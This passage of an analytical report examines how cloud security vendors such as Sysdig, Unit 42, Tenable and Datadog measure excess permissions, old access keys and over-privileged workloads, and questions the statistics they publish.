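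Sysdig therefore removed the 11% of organisations with excessive numbers of users or service accounts. The averages fell to 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, or 35 service accounts per user. If both sets of figures are plain averages over organisations, the excluded 11% had nearly nine-tenths of all the service accounts. The filtered averages describe an ordinary customer better, but they leave out some of the organisations where workload identities have multiplied most.

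The 35 to one ratio is not good evidence of growth. A year earlier, Sysdig had put workload identities at 63% of cloud users and roles, or 1.7 for each person, and a twentyfold rise in twelve months is implausible. Its figure had also fallen from 88% in the 2022 edition to 58% in 2023. Sysdig suggested at the time that customers might have given more employees access or cut down on machine identities. A change in how it counted could have produced the fall just as easily, as the Azure anomaly shows.

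### Administrator rights combined with unrotated keys

Sysdig defined a service account as risky if it had administrator-level access and its access keys were not rotated. It defined a user as risky if they were "without MFA enabled or rotating access keys". MFA is multifactor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Sysdig found risky service accounts in 60% of organisations and risky users in 8%. It divided the first figure by the second and concluded that service accounts were "7.5x more risky than users".

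Sysdig's definition of a risky service account combines administrator permissions with unrotated keys. Each makes the other worse, because the key gives full access and keeps working. Rotating the key after a theft may be too late, since the thief could already have used it to create other identities and keys, which stay valid when the original stops working. Microsoft counted unrotated keys and administrators separately, whereas Sysdig counts identities that have both weaknesses.

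Sysdig doesn't say after how many days a key counts as unrotated, or how it treated identities that have no long-lived keys, such as the role on our backup job's virtual machine. If its software recorded the lack of a key as a failure to rotate, the 60% includes organisations that had followed the providers' advice and got rid of their keys.

The definition of a risky user is also unclear. It could cover users who lack either protection or only those who lack both. The second reading would make it easier to understand why only 8% of organisations had a risky user. Under the first reading, 92% of organisations would have had no users without multifactor authentication. That would be surprising, because two years earlier, in 2023, Sysdig had scored its customers on accounts that had administrator access, no multifactor authentication and at least 90 days of inactivity, and credited only 16%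 with strong practices. Nearly 15% of organisations had no user accounts in the cloud, probably because their staff logged in through an outside service, so they could not have a risky user. Among the rest, about 9% had one.

The two definitions also use different criteria. Only service accounts need administrator rights to qualify, and failing to use multifactor authentication is a criterion that can apply only to people, since a script can't receive a code on a phone. These differences would make a ratio between the two groups hard to interpret even if Sysdig had counted identities.

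### Why "7.5x" is not the risk of each identity

Like Microsoft's figures for unrotated keys, Sysdig's percentages count organisations with at least one case, so they rise with the number of identities. If each of *n* identities has the same chance *p* of being risky, independently of the others, then

*chance of at least one risky identity = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose that service accounts and users are equally safe, and that *p* is 0.02% for both. With Sysdig's filtered averages, the results are

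*5,330 service accounts: 1 − 0.9998⁵³³⁰ ≈ 66%*

*152 users: 1 − 0.9998¹⁵² ≈ 3%*

About two-thirds of organisations would have a risky service account, and one in 33 would have a risky user. By Sysdig's method, service accounts would then appear 22 times as risky as users, even though the two are equally risky by assumption.

The actual ratio of 7.5 is well below 22, which suggests that each user was more likely to be risky than each service account. The reported 60% and 8% imply a 0.017% chance that a service account was risky and a 0.055% chance that a user was. On these assumptions, users were about three times as likely to be risky, the opposite of Sysdig's conclusion. Using the unfiltered averages of 41,605 and 915, users would be about four times as likely to be risky.

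This calculation doesn't establish the reverse of Sysdig's claim, because it makes the poor assumption that service accounts are risky independently of one another. Risky accounts are likely to come in clusters. A team may use one template to create all its service accounts, and if the template grants administrator rights and a key that nobody rotates, every account made from it will be risky. The formula also treats all organisations as average in size, although they vary a good deal. The table shows how much the result depends on the number of risky identities in each affected organisation.

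| Assumption | Risky service accounts | Risky users | Riskier kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each affected organisation has exactly one | 0.011% | 0.053% | Users, by 4.7 times |
| Every identity has an independent chance | 0.017% | 0.055% | Users, by 3.2 times |
| Each affected organisation has 200 risky service accounts or one risky user | 2.3% | 0.053% | Service accounts, by 43 times |

All three rows are consistent with the published 60% and 8%. Sysdig could choose between them by dividing the number of risky service accounts by the total number of service accounts, and doing the same for users. It presumably has the counts it needs.

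The 60% figure is still useful to a security chief, because an intruder needs only one administrator's key and, if Sysdig's definition worked as intended, most organisations had at least one. But the figure can't be used to rank people against software.

### Human accounts in the 2026 edition

The following year, Morin (2026), in *Cloud security has hit its human limits*, Sysdig's summary of the ninth edition of its report, writes that humans are "still more risky than machine identities", although they make up only 2.8% of the accounts analysed. The word "still" is odd, because Sysdig had said the opposite the year before. *How the Cloud Security Reckoning Is Reshaping Defense*, a trade-press account from Security Buzz, also describes human accounts as disproportionately risky. Neither source explains what makes an account risky or how much riskier the human accounts are.

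The ranking may have reversed because Sysdig switched from counting organisations to counting identities. "Disproportionately" would then mean that people account for more than 2.8% of the risky identities. The 2025 data could have supported the same statement, since users were 2.8% of identities in that edition and, under the independent-chance assumption, about 8% of the risky ones. The reversal would then reflect a corrected method, and neither people nor software need have become safer. It is equally possible that the definition of "risky" changed, or that the new definition gives more weight to multifactor authentication, which only people can neglect.

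In the press release, Sysdig (2026) cited the 2.8% human share as evidence of a "growing chasm" between human and machine identities, and linked it to automation and the popularity of AI coding agents. The chasm doesn't appear to have grown, because the filtered averages for 2025 (152 users among 5,482 identities) also give 2.8%. The unfiltered averages give 2.2%, which would mean the human share rose.

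The 2025 and 2026 samples may not be comparable. Sysdig based the 2026 edition on "hundreds of thousands of cloud identities", fewer than the 1.6 million unassigned service accounts that a single organisation had in 2025. The new sample must have excluded that organisation or counted its accounts differently. If the organisations in the new sample had about 5,500 identities each, like those in the filtered 2025 sample, it would have covered roughly 40 to 180 organisations.

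Sysdig gave no figure for unused permissions when it announced the 2026 edition. The press release and Morin's summary contain none, and the page where Sysdig (2026) offers the full report lists identity management among its key insights only as something that must become continuous and automated. The full report may contain a new usage ratio, but the last one Sysdig publicised was the 98% of 2024. Sysdig's series, like Microsoft's, therefore has no publicised usage ratio for the period in which AI agents became common.

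### Excess permissions as a "tolerable" risk

Sysdig changed its tone as well as its measure in 2025. In the two earlier editions it had told customers to trim permissions. In 2023 it advised them to apply least privilege to software just as they did to people, and to delete unused test accounts. In 2024 it wrote that machine identities had "no excuse" for such broad permissions, since software has a specific purpose and doesn't move between projects as employees do. In 2025 Sysdig still said that excess permissions significantly increase the risk of a breach, but it acknowledged that some organisations regard them as "an accepted and tolerable risk that expedites business operations". It advised those organisations to put other protections in place.

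Sysdig cites no survey or interviews showing that companies have accepted the risk of unused permissions. It may have inferred this because the permissions are still there, but they would also still be there if nobody had ever thought about them. A company that has weighed the risk might reasonably focus on other work, whereas one that has never looked doesn't know whether its unused permissions include the right to delete every backup.

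The argument for leaving some things alone resembles Sysdig's approach to software flaws. Sysdig advises customers to start by fixing the vulnerable packages that a program actually loads, which in 2023 were only 15% of those with serious, fixable flaws. Likewise, in 2025 it gave unused service accounts a low priority compared with vulnerabilities in use. But an intruder can use an unused permission immediately, whereas a package that never runs offers little to exploit. An unused service account is a minor risk if it has no valid credential and nobody else can act through it. If it has an administrator's key in an old repository, it belongs near the top of the list, which is also where Sysdig's own definition of a risky service account would place it.

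Sysdig first recommends multifactor authentication, which does not help protect unattended jobs such as backups. For service accounts, it advises organisations to store long-lived keys securely and rotate them, but neither step reduces the keys' permissions.

Its third suggestion, which concerns trust relationships, deals more directly with permissions. A trust relationship is a rule that allows one identity to take on another for a limited time. The company in our example could move the four permissions for the yearly recovery rehearsal from the backup job's everyday role to a separate role, which the job could assume when the rehearsal is due. The rule has to limit when the job can do this. If the job can assume the recovery role on any night, an intruder who controls the job can too, and needs only one more step to use the four permissions.

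By 2026 the advice had shifted again, towards automation. Morin argues that human-driven identity management isn't working and that security teams should set policies for machines to enforce, instead of reviewing permissions by hand. In *Cloud Environments Have Scaled Beyond Human Limits*, an article on the report for the security news site SecureWorld, Sivesind (2026) reasons that a permission granted at 9:00 may be a liability by 9:05, because the container that needed it has already gone. This reasoning supports just-in-time access, and also favours the kind of product Sysdig sells. Sysdig reported that the number of organisations that automatically stop suspicious processes had risen by 140% in a year, but stopping a process does not remove permissions from the identity that ran it.

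## Palo Alto Networks and Tenable: how many identities hold excess permissions

Microsoft and Sysdig mainly reported the share of permissions that goes unused. Palo Alto Networks and Tenable, which also sell cloud security software, counted the identities and organisations that hold excess permissions. Palo Alto Networks found excess permissions in 99% of identities in 2022, and Tenable found serious excess in 23% in 2024. The two companies studied different customers, but the gap probably comes more from what they counted as excess.

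### Why one unused permission is enough

*Identity and Access Management* (2022), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, covers over 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at about 200 organisations. Unit 42 analysed these organisations, all customers of the company's product Prisma Cloud, between January and March 2022. They averaged about 3,400 identities each, so the sample probably leans towards large companies.

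The researchers worked out each identity's effective permissions, meaning what it can do once all the relevant policies are combined, and checked whether it had used each one. They called an identity "overly permissive" if it held any permission it had not used in the past 60 days. By this definition, 99% of identities were overly permissive.

By this definition, the log forwarder that uses 8 of its 10 permissions and the backup job that uses 6 of 200 both count as overly permissive. Even if the company cut the backup role to the 12 permissions it needs over a year, the role would still count as overly permissive in most 60-day periods, because the yearly rehearsal and a half-yearly copy rarely fall within the same two months. A thorough clean-up could therefore leave the 99% figure unchanged.

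An identity with many permissions will seldom use every one of them in two months, even if it uses most. Suppose that each of its *n* permissions has a chance *q* of use within the window, independently of the others. Then

*chance that no permission goes unused = qⁿ*

If *q* is 90%, an identity with 10 permissions has a 35% chance of passing, and one with 50 has a 0.5% chance. If every identity in a company held 50 such permissions, 99.5% of identities would be overly permissive, even though they used 90% of their permissions on average. The 99% figure on its own is therefore compatible with very few unused permissions. Unit 42's other data suggest there are a great many, since the usage rates it gives for five kinds of policy are all below 4%.

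An identity can also be counted in the 99% because the default logs omit some of its activity, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many of its customers had switched on fuller logging. Unit 42 also restates its finding as 99% of roles, groups and accounts having privileges that "exceed their intended purpose". Sixty days without use doesn't show that, because a permission needed only for the yearly rehearsal can go unused for that long and still serve its purpose.

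Unit 42 gives no separate figure for workload identities. If they made up at least half of the sample, the overall result means that at most 2% of them were free of excess permissions, even if no other identities were.

### Policies written by providers and by customers

Unit 42 also compared policies written by cloud providers with those written by customers, which helps explain the excess permissions. Provider-written policies made up 43% of the policies in AWS environments and 87% in Azure. On average, they granted 2.5 times as many permissions as customer-written policies, and their usage rate was 2.3 times lower.

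These two ratios nearly cancel out. Suppose a typical customer-written policy grants 600 permissions, and the identity that holds it uses 2% of them, or 12. The matching provider-written policy would grant 1,500, of which the identity would use 0.87%, or 13. Almost all of the additional 900 permissions would be surplus. This inference is rough, because multiplying two averages doesn't give the average number used, but it is what one would expect of policies meant to suit every customer.

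Customers' own policies also fall short of least privilege. In this example they leave 588 permissions unused, compared with 1,487 for the provider's. If a company replaced every ready-made policy with one written to its usual standard, it would cut unused permissions by about 60%, but nearly all its identities would still be overly permissive. Unit 42 notes that providers offer ways to reduce the permissions in their ready-made policies, but many customers don't take full advantage of them.

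The comparison may also exaggerate the providers' share of the blame. Teams probably write their own policy when they know exactly what a program does, and use a ready-made one when the job is broad or still undefined. In Unit 42's lists of the most used provider policies, Contributor and Owner rank highest for Azure, and AdministratorAccess is third for AWS. Some teams that chose these wanted full control and would have written an equally broad policy themselves. Unit 42 would have had to compare similar programs under both kinds of policy to separate the effect of using a ready-made policy from the effect of the job.

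A count of permissions doesn't measure how much damage they could allow. ReadOnlyAccess, the most used AWS policy, lets an identity view resources across many services, so its holder will usually leave most of it unused. An intruder with that identity could read things they shouldn't but could not delete a database. A much shorter policy that allowed only deletion would look better in Unit 42's statistics but could allow more damage.

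### How Tenable rates excess permissions

Unit 42 had reason to worry about unused permissions of every kind, because all five of the criminal groups it studied that attack cloud systems collect cloud credentials. TeamTNT, the best known, broke into machines and containers, searched them for access keys, and used the keys to list what else it could reach. But these groups mostly made money by mining cryptocurrency, which takes no cloud permissions on a machine they already control. They would gain very little from an unused permission to view support requests, while one to start virtual machines would let them rent more computers at the victim's expense.

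Tenable (2024) tried to take such differences into account. Its software rates the severity of each permission as low, medium, high or critical, using separate logic for each cloud provider. The severity depends on what the permission allows, such as access to data, changes to infrastructure, or privilege escalation, in which an identity gains more rights than it was granted. It also depends on other factors, including credentials, exposure, the sensitivity of what is at stake and whether multifactor authentication is on. Tenable (2026) describes identities with critical excess permissions as those that have administrator rights or can escalate to them.

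The risk from an excess permission can depend as much on the circumstances as on the action it allows. Tenable's *Don't Let Your Cloud Security Catch a Bad Case of Permission Creep* contrasts a user with administrator access to an unimportant development server with a service account that has excessive permissions on a database of customer data. Tenable calls the user "a concern" and writes that the service account could set off a crisis.

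The usage ratio can also be a poor guide to severity. Suppose a deployment script uses nine of its ten permissions, and the tenth allows it to attach new policies to its own role. Its usage ratio of 90% is far above any average that Microsoft or Sysdig reported. But anyone who steals its credential can attach the administrator policy and do anything in the account, so the unused permission is critical by Tenable's 2026 description.

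Tenable doesn't publish the weights or thresholds behind its ratings, so outsiders can't recalculate them, which is also true of Microsoft's Permission Creep Index. Tenable's 2024 report also doesn't define "excessive" or say how long a permission must go unused to qualify. The ratings depend on circumstances, so they can change while the permissions stay the same. If a company starts storing customer records in a bucket, for example, permission to read that bucket may become high-severity the same day. Rating permissions this way helps a security team decide what to fix first, but it makes trends over several years harder to interpret.

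Across AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, Tenable found critical or high-severity excess permissions in 23% of identities, including both people and software. On AWS, it found critical excess in 35% of human identities and 5% of non-human ones. In one Tenable chart, 87% of people on AWS have critical or high-severity excess. In another, which covers only AWS roles, the share is 34% for people and 22% for software. The first chart may cover only identities with excess permissions, because its severity ratings add up to 100% without including any identities that had none.

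Tenable suggests that software did better because developers create its roles from templates with permissions already narrowed to the job. If teams wrote those templates for their own programs, this can be consistent with Unit 42's finding that ready-made policies are broader. The rating method may also contribute to the difference, since it takes multifactor authentication into account.

Tenable's ranking reversed in its 2026 report, which also covers roles that AI services can assume. Tenable put the risk at 52% for non-human identities and 37% for people. Sysdig's ranking reversed in the opposite direction between 2025 and 2026, so the two companies now disagree about which group is riskier.

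### Old and unused keys in 84% of organisations

Tenable's best-known result is that, between January and June 2024, 84.2% of organisations had at least one unused or long-standing access key with excess permissions rated critical or high. Tenable recommends rotating keys every three months but doesn't say whether it used that limit in its count.

Like Sysdig's 60% for risky service accounts, this figure is the share of organisations with at least one case. Tenable also gives the far lower shares of individual identities, for AWS's IAM users (accounts with long-term credentials for people or software) and Google Cloud's service accounts. It gives similar pairs of figures for what it calls the "toxic cloud trilogy", a workload that is reachable from the internet, has a critical software flaw and has a highly privileged identity.

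| Finding, 2024 report | Organisations with at least one | Share of individual identities or workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Unused key with critical or high excess permissions | 84.2%, together with unrotated keys | 16% of AWS IAM users; 12% of Google Cloud service accounts |
| Unrotated key with critical or high excess permissions | Included above | 12% of AWS IAM users; 16% of Google Cloud service accounts |
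| Toxic cloud trilogy | 38%, AWS and Google Cloud only | About 1% of workloads, Azure included |

Although 84% of organisations have dangerous keys, most AWS users and Google Cloud service accounts in Tenable's data had no unused key with dangerous permissions. The 84% is still alarming, since an intruder needs only one such key.

Tenable examined millions of cloud resources but doesn't state how many organisations they belonged to. In one chart, the shares of organisations with at least one, five and ten machines that combine all three weaknesses are 38.18%, 27.27% and 14.55%. These equal 21, 15 and 8 out of 55, so the chart probably covers 55 organisations or a multiple of 55. If the figure for access keys also came from about 55 organisations, its margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points either way, even if Tenable's customers were a random sample, which they are not.

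Tenable (2025) announced the next report, which used data from October 2024 to March 2025, but gave no new share for risky keys. It reported that the share of organisations with a toxic trilogy had fallen from 38% to 29%. With 55 organisations in each sample, that would be a drop from 21 to 16, which could easily happen by chance.

The 2026 report put the share of organisations with risky access keys at 65%, using data from April to October 2025. Nuth (2026), in *The State of Cloud and AI Security in 2026*, takes this as a sign of growing maturity and calls the earlier 84.2% a "peak". Nuth, who works for Tenable, gives no figure from before that, so it isn't clear that there was a peak. The fall of 19 points is larger than chance would usually produce with 55 organisations in each sample. But the mix of customers or the ratings may have changed, and Tenable's existing customers had software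 that flagged their risky keys.

If the fall is real, the number of risky keys may have fallen faster than the share of organisations that have them. Suppose organisations are alike and risky keys occur independently of one another. Then

*average number of risky keys per organisation = −ln(1 − share of organisations with at least one)*

The average would be 1.85 risky keys per organisation at 84.2% and 1.05 at 65%, a reduction of 43%. An organisation with five risky keys stays in the count until it has dealt with all five. Both averages are probably too low, since risky keys tend to cluster.

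In its 2026 findings, Tenable links 17% of unused or unrotated credentials to critical administrative privileges, so most of the rest presumably carry high-severity permissions short of full control.

### Counting every surplus or only the dangerous ones

The two designs produce different results for the same identities. The ratings in the table below are estimates based on Tenable's published criteria, and the logs are assumed to be complete.

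| Identity | Permissions used | Most harmful unused permission | Unit 42's test | Likely Tenable rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log forwarder | 8 of 10 | View the settings of a test machine | Overly permissive | Low |
| Backup job | 6 of 200 | Delete the company's databases | Overly permissive | High or critical |
| Deployment script | 9 of 10 | Attach a policy to its own role | Overly permissive | Critical |
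| Backup job after a strict clean-up | 6 of 6 | None | Passes | No excess |

Unit 42's test treats the first three identities alike, so a security team can't use it to decide where to begin. But anyone with the permission records and logs can repeat it without accepting a vendor's view of what is dangerous. The results are good evidence that least privilege, taken literally, is almost absent from large companies' clouds, but they don't show how much harm an intruder could do there.

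Tenable's ratings take harm into account directly and would put the deployment script near the top of the list. If the 99% and the 23% applied to the same identities, about three-quarters of all identities would have unused permissions but none that Tenable considers serious, and the company could leave those until later. The comparison is rough because the samples are different and two years apart, but it suggests how much work a severity rating could save.

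The saving depends on accurate ratings, and a permission that looks harmless can lead to a dangerous one. In 2025 Tenable found that 54% of organisations kept at least one secret, such as a password or access key, in the task definitions (configuration files) of ECS, an AWS service that runs containers. If one of these files contains an administrator's key, anyone with permission to read it can become an administrator. Tenable includes sensitivity and exposure in its ratings, so its software might flag that permission as risky, but only if it has detected the key.

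Some permissions are more dangerous together than separately. The right to start a virtual machine and the right to give it a role might each deserve only a moderate rating, but the two together might deserve a higher one. In 2026 Tenable referred to identities that can escalate to administrator, which suggests that it looks for such combinations. The 2024 report describes a rating for each permission but doesn't explain how the software rates combinations.

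Neither company counts the danger of permissions in regular use. Both methods would find no excess permissions in the backup job in the last row of the table after its clean-up. But the job still deletes old snapshots every night, and an intruder who stole its credential could use the same permission to delete recent ones too.

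## Datadog's measurements of old access keys and over-privileged workloads

Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring software, counts the identities that hold old access keys. Microsoft and Sysdig counted organisations with at least one unrotated key, which is more likely the more keys an organisation has. In 2025 Datadog found that over half of the AWS users and Google Cloud service accounts with an active key had one that was more than a year old. It has also measured how many virtual machines have a role that would give an intruder access to data or other machines across a whole account.

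### Which identities Datadog counts

The series began in 2022 with Datadog's *State of AWS Security*, which covered just over 600 organisations. Later editions draw on thousands of customers that use AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. The 2023 edition, *State of Cloud Security*, included only customers of Datadog's security product, and Datadog warned that they were probably more careful than average. The 2024 edition added customers of its monitoring and logging products, who may pay less attention to security. The wider sample could therefore explain some of the change between the 2023 and 2024 results.

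On AWS, Datadog looks at IAM users with at least one active access key. If a user has several active keys, Datadog counts only the oldest, which is reasonable because that key still works. On Google Cloud, it looks at enabled service accounts with an active key, excluding accounts that Google manages. In Entra ID (formerly Azure AD), Microsoft's identity directory, it looks at applications with an active password, which works much like an access key.

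The percentages are therefore not shares of all identities. The role on our backup job's virtual machine has no long-lived key, so it isn't counted. But the AWS figures do include some people, because an IAM user can belong to an employee or a program.

The 2022 edition shows how much the choice of group matters. Among IAM users with an active key, 76% had one older than 90 days, but among all IAM users the share was 60%. The difference is larger on the other clouds. In 2023, Datadog found active keys on 76% of IAM users, 50% of Azure applications and 27% of Google Cloud service accounts. If the same proportions held a year later, the 2024 figures for keys over a year old would convert as follows:

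*AWS: 0.76 × 60% = 46% of all IAM users*

*Azure: 0.50 × 46% = 23% of all applications*

*Google Cloud: 0.27 × 62% = 17% of all service accounts*

Google Cloud has the highest share in Datadog's own figures but the lowest after the conversion. Datadog suspected that accounts run by Google had lowered the 27%, so it may be too low, but it would have to more than double to come close to AWS's.

### Keys that are one and three years old

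The 2025 figures below come from Datadog's press release announcing that year's edition of *State of Cloud Security* (Datadog, 2025). The 2026 figures and the history of three-year-old keys come from the 2026 edition (Datadog, 2026), which uses data from September 2026.

| Identities with an active key | AWS IAM users | Google Cloud service accounts | Entra ID applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key older than one year, 2024 | 60% | 62% | 46% |
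| Key older than one year, 2025 | 59% | 55% | 40% |
| Key created in the past year, 2026 | 43% | 41% | 66% |
| Key older than three years, 2023 | 20% | About 17% | – |
| Key older than three years, 2026 | 30% | 29% | About 13%, after a peak of about 17% in 2024 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a key more than a year old hardly changed on AWS and fell by six or seven percentage points on the other two clouds. The 2023 edition reports only that roughly half of access keys across the three clouds were more than a year old, so it isn't a good starting point for this series.

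The rise in three-year-old keys on AWS and Google Cloud could come from neglect, but companies could also produce it by getting rid of newer keys. For example, if a company has 100 IAM users with active keys, 20 of whom have a key more than three years old, and it moves 33 of the others to roles, the share with a very old key rises from 20% to 30% (20 of 67). If a company banned new keys altogether, its share would climb towards 100% until it dealt with the old ones.

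There is some evidence of such a shift. The share of organisations whose staff sign in to the AWS console only through a central login, without IAM users, rose from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026. But Datadog doesn't publish the number of keys, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase in the share of old keys comes from fewer new keys and how much from more old ones. Either way, every key in the 2026 group existed before September 2023 and hasn't been replaced, despite three years of advice to do so.

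Entra ID may have moved in the opposite direction because its application passwords, unlike AWS access keys, have an expiry date, so forgotten passwords eventually stop working.

### Why the 2026 figure doesn't continue the series

In 2026 Datadog stopped reporting the share of identities with a key older than one year and instead reported the share with a key created in the past year. An identity can have both, so subtracting the new figures from 100 does not reliably give the share with an old key. Doing so would give 57% for AWS, 59% for Google Cloud and 34% for Entra ID, which would suggest that Google Cloud had worsened by four points since 2025 and Entra ID had improved by six.

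The subtraction works only if no identity has both a new key and an old one. Otherwise, for identities with at least one key,

*share with an old key = 100% − share with a new key + share with both*

If 15 of every 100 Google Cloud service accounts had both an old key and a new one, the share with an old key would be 74%, not 59%. Having both is quite normal, because careful teams create the new key and switch the program to it before deleting the old one, and some teams forget to delete it. The subtraction therefore gives minimums. For AWS it might be exact, because Datadog's method considers only each user's oldest key, but the phrase "have active keys created in the past year" could also cover users who have an older key.

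The subtraction could also overstate the problem. Datadog's method counts only identities with an active key, but the sentence that reports the new figures refers simply to IAM users, service accounts and applications. If Datadog divided by all of them, the remainder would include identities with no key.

The new figure is also harder to interpret as good or bad. A company that replaced every key every 90 days would score 100%, and so would one that had just started using the cloud and was rapidly creating keys. Datadog treats new keys as a future problem because they "then age into risk". That is fair for AWS and Google Cloud, where old keys have become more common. It fits Entra ID less well, because two-thirds of applications there have a recent password and the share of very old passwords has fallen.

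### Old keys that nobody uses

In 2024, 60% of AWS IAM users with an active access key had a year-old key. Over half of those users also had credentials that nobody had used for more than 90 days, so over 30% of all IAM users with an active key had one that was both old and apparently abandoned. Datadog said companies "could trivially" remove these credentials.

A key that has gone unused for 90 days might still be needed for something like a yearly recovery rehearsal. This is easier to test for a key than for most permissions, because an administrator can disable the key and re-enable it if anyone complains. AWS also records when each key was last used, so a security team doesn't have to work that out from logs.

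The 2023 edition had described unused keys as a growing problem. According to Datadog, 49% of IAM users with active keys had one that had gone unused for 90 days, up from 40% a year before. One in three had a key that was over a year old and unused for 30 days, up from 25%. The 2022 report's data table, however, gives the two earlier figures as shares of all IAM users, including those without keys. It also implies that 79% of IAM users had an active key (60% ÷ 76%). Converting the 2022 figures to the 2023 group gives

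*39% ÷ 0.79 = 49%, against 49% in 2023*

*25% ÷ 0.79 = 32%, against one in three in 2023*

The reported deterioration almost disappears. The first conversion is rough because the 2022 figure also includes users with an unused console password. The second is also somewhat uncertain because the main text of the 2022 report describes the 25% as a share of users with active keys. Still, the most likely reading is that about half of key-holding users had an unused key in both years.

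### Keyless sign-in for build pipelines

New systems increasingly avoid long-lived keys. Datadog's clearest evidence for this comes from build pipelines, the automated scripts that test and deploy software each time developers change the code. A pipeline usually has broad rights in the cloud because it installs everything else there. Many teams store a long-lived key in the pipeline's settings, where a malicious software package or a configuration mistake can expose it.

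The alternative uses OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. When a pipeline runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub gives it a signed token that names the code repository. The pipeline sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature and the role's trust rule, then returns temporary credentials. People call this keyless sign-in because the company has no cloud key to store or lose.

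| Sign-in method, organisations using GitHub Actions, 2026 | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless only | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| Both keyless and long-lived credentials | 22% | 13% | 52% |
| Long-lived credentials only | 24% | 65% | 43% |

On AWS, the share of organisations using only keyless sign-in rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The share on Azure is only 5%, but most Azure organisations have started using keyless sign-in and haven't finished switching. An organisation with 49 keyless pipelines and one pipeline that still uses a stored password belongs in the middle row. Large organisations with many old pipelines will find it hardest to reach the top row.

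Datadog took these figures from customers' logs by searching for sign-ins from the network addresses that GitHub publishes for its own machines. The count would miss GitHub Actions jobs that companies run on their own machines. The logs also show only the credentials that pipelines used. If a team switched a pipeline to keyless sign-in but forgot to delete the old key, the organisation would count as using only keyless sign-in even though the key was still valid. That key would still appear in Datadog's figures on key age, a year older in each edition, so the share of three-year-old keys can rise even as keyless sign-in spreads.

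### Virtual machines and clusters with too much access

A virtual machine fetches its role's temporary credentials from a local address called the instance metadata service. An intruder who breaks into a web application on the machine can often fetch them too, and then do whatever the role allows. In 2023 and 2024, Datadog examined the roles on EC2 instances, AWS's virtual machines, and sorted the dangerous ones into four overlapping groups.

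| What the role on an EC2 instance allows | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator: every action on every resource, without conditions | 1.5% | Under 1% |
| Privilege escalation: for example, creating a user, giving it administrator rights and making a key for it | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Lateral movement: for example, sending commands to other machines in the account | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Broad data access: for example, listing all storage buckets and reading their contents | 20% | 17.6% |
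| At least one of these | 23% | Over 18% |

A role belongs in one of the last three groups if its policies allow a listed combination of actions on all resources, or if it has a ready-made AWS policy that does. The test therefore accounts for actions that are dangerous in combination, such as starting a virtual machine and handing it a role. Datadog has published most of its lists, so other researchers can repeat much of the test, which they can't do with Tenable's ratings or Microsoft's Permission Creep Index.

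"Over-privileged" in these reports refers to what a role allows, whether or not the machine has ever used it. A search program whose job is to read every bucket every night counts as over-privileged, while a machine with 194 unused permissions to view settings doesn't. The test is a better measure than the usage ratio of what an intruder could do, but it can't identify permissions the machine doesn't need for its job.

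Twice a year, our backup job changes the sharing settings of a disk snapshot. An intruder could use the same permission to share a snapshot with an outside account and read the whole disk there. If the job's role can also list snapshots, and both permissions apply to all resources, the machine meets Datadog's definition of broad data access. The company can't delete the sharing permission because the job needs it, but it could limit the permission to snapshots the job creates. That would take the role out of Datadog's count without removing any actions from its policy.

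Datadog found that a little over 18% of instances were over-privileged in 2024. Nearly all of these had broad data access (17.6% of all instances), while fewer than 3% of all instances could give themselves administrator access. Datadog's list of ready-made policies that grant broad data access includes ReadOnlyAccess, which Unit 42 found to be the AWS policy its customers used most.

These shares of machines also help explain Microsoft's finding that over 70% of AWS accounts had a virtual machine with access to all S3 buckets. If each machine independently has a 20% chance of such access, an account with six machines has a 74% chance of having at least one machine with it (1 − 0.8⁶). Machines in one account often share a role, so this is only a rough check, but the two results are more consistent than they look.

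All the AWS shares fell between 2023 and 2024, and the share open to privilege escalation fell by more than half. The improvement may well be real, especially since the sample had grown to include customers without Datadog's security product. But the 2023 edition listed the combinations of permissions it counted as privilege escalation and the 2024 methodology doesn't, so a change of definition could also have contributed. In 2023 Datadog disregarded organisation-wide service control policies and permissions boundaries, which cap what a role can do, so some of the machines it counted could do less than their roles suggested. It also missed machines whose policies listed each bucket by name instead of using a wildcard.

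Google Cloud workloads are over-privileged mainly because of a default setting. A virtual machine can run under its project's default service account, which often has the broad Editor role. An access scope then limits what the machine's credentials can do. With an unrestricted scope, the machine can change almost anything in the project, and with a read-only storage scope, it can read all of the project's buckets. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of machines using the default account with an unrestricted scope fell from 20% to 13%, but the share using it with a read-only storage scope rose from 17% to 20%, so the total fell only from 37% to 33%. The risk fell more than the total did, because an intruder who can only read files can't delete the project's databases.

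A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines that runs containers and moves them around as needed. A dangerous role is a greater risk in a cluster because one machine may run dozens of applications. By default, an intruder who breaks into one container can steal the credentials of the machine underneath it, and so gain permissions that other applications on the machine need. In 2024, 10% of clusters on Amazon's Kubernetes service had at least one group of machines with a dangerous role, by the same tests as for single machines. The share on Google's service was 15%, but the two figures are not comparable. Datadog counted only accounts with the Editor or Owner role on Google's service, while on AWS it also counted roles that could only read every storage bucket.

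Of the 15% for Google Cloud clusters, six percentage points came from the default service account and nine from accounts that customers had set up. Datadog's 33% for single Google Cloud virtual machines is probably too low, because it covers only the default account.

A year later, Datadog Security Labs (2025) put the over-privileged shares at 23% of Google Cloud's virtual machines and 11% of its clusters. If the definitions stayed the same, the machine figure fell by ten points in a year, more than twice as much as in the year before. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Datadog researcher Christophe Tafani-Dereeper (2025) nevertheless warns that seemingly harmless policies can lead to full control, and gives the example of a ready-made AWS policy for buying software in its marketplace. Anyone who holds it can start a virtual machine with an administrator's role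 and take over the account. The study's 2026 edition has no new figures on over-privileged machines or clusters, although it counts long-lived keys for AI services.

### Rotating keys or removing them

Microsoft and Tenable both recommend rotating keys about every three months, to limit how long a stolen copy works. Suppose a company replaces a key every 90 days and disables the old one immediately, and a thief copies it at a random moment. The chance that the copy still works *d* days later is

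*1 − d ÷ 90, for up to 90 days*

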